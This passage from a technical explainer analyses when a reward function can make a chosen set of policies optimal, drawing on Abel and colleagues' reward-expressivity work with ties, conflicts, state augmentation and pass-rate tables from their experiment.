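If Alice doesn't need both π11 and π22 to be optimal, she can ask for just one of them. A single policy can't create a conflict, so only a tie could still prevent a suitable reward from existing. The agent will behave acceptably, but it loses the choice between the two policies. If she instead added the missing policies, all four would be acceptable and the task would exclude nothing.

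She can also add information to the state. The extended abstract suggests treating a failed set as a sign that the state representation may be insufficient for the task. On the grid, the right direction depends on which way the robot was going, and the cell alone doesn't record that. If the state also includes the direction of the first move, a reward of −1 for reversing and 0 otherwise makes both ways around optimal and rules out stepping back and forth.

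This repair changes the environment, which Abel and colleagues deliberately hold fixed, and it can change the meaning of the task. Suppose that in the running example Alice adds the first action of each run to the state and penalizes any later action that differs from it. The agent can then take a1 throughout when it starts in s0 and a2 throughout when it starts in s1. Each run is consistent, but the agent follows neither π11 nor π22.

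### When the set is not to blame

A certificate may also indicate that a restriction on the reward is the cause. For example, no state-only reward works for {π11} from s0, because π11 and π12 visit each state equally often. In this case, Alice should lift the restriction before she changes the set.

When one program covers several environments, the certificate shows which of them clash. In the earlier example with {π11, π21, π22} and a mirror-image environment, the sum of the two environments' equations simplifies to

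[R(s0, a2) − R(s0, a1)] + [R(s1, a1) − R(s1, a2)] = 0.

The mirror image requires the first bracket to be positive, and the original environment requires the second to be positive. The contradiction uses constraints from both environments, so dropping either environment would remove it.

### The expressivity experiment

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random acceptable sets for each data point and ran Algorithm 1 on each set, for both the standard and the looser version. The default environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. In nearly every setting, some sets failed. The realizable fraction fell as the sets grew larger or their policies became less alike, and was higher for the looser version. The reported fractions do not separate ties from conflicts.

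The all-state test gives a baseline without ties. Every set of one policy passes, and so do 324 of the 3,240 pairs. Each of the 81 policies has 8 neighbours, and the product is halved because it counts every pair twice. The table extends the earlier count to the five set sizes that Abel and colleagues plotted.

| Policies in the set | Sets that pass the all-state test | All sets of that size | Share |
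|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 100% |
| 2 | 324 | 3,240 | 10% |
| 3 | 108 | 85,320 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 486 | 1,663,740 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0 | 25,621,596 | 0% |

The same shares apply under the start-state criterion if every policy reaches every state. Conflicts alone then make almost every random set of three or more fail.

The number of ties in the experiment depends on the transition probabilities, which Abel and colleagues drew from what they call a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution with parameters of 1/4. If they used a Dirichlet distribution, every transition has a positive probability, every policy reaches every state, and exact ties cannot occur. But about 9% of the probabilities would be below one in ten thousand, so some margins could be too small for a solver to distinguish from zero. If they instead used counts sampled from such a distribution, some probabilities could be exactly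 zero, which allows exact ties.

Ties matter most in the part of the experiment that varies the transitions from deterministic to completely random. In a deterministic environment where each action leads to a randomly chosen state, a policy reaches all four states with probability 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 9%. So roughly 91% of one-policy sets would fail the start-state test, all because of ties, even though every one passes the all-state test.

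Conflicts alone can produce the trend with similarity. Abel and colleagues built sets of less similar policies by copying one policy and, with some probability in each state, replacing its action with a random one. Suppose a set contains the original policy and one such copy, and every policy reaches every state. The set passes if the two policies differ in at most one state. The chance of this is 98% when the replacement probability is 0.1, 59% when it is 0.5 and 11% when it is 1.

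The default set size is less clear. The appendix gives it as two in one sentence, but in another describes drawing it at random between 1 and the number of policies. If all 81 sizes were equally likely, only about 2.6% of sets would pass the all-state test, and almost all of those would contain either one policy or all 81.

Set size also affects how to read the gap between the two versions. If the reward can depend freely on state and action, sets of two cannot contribute to the gap, because the looser version never helps them. Any gap in plots that use only pairs would have to come from a restriction on the reward or from numerical error. For larger sets, the gap is the only part of the results with a clear cause. A set that passes the looser version but fails the standard one has no ties, so a conflict must have caused the failure.
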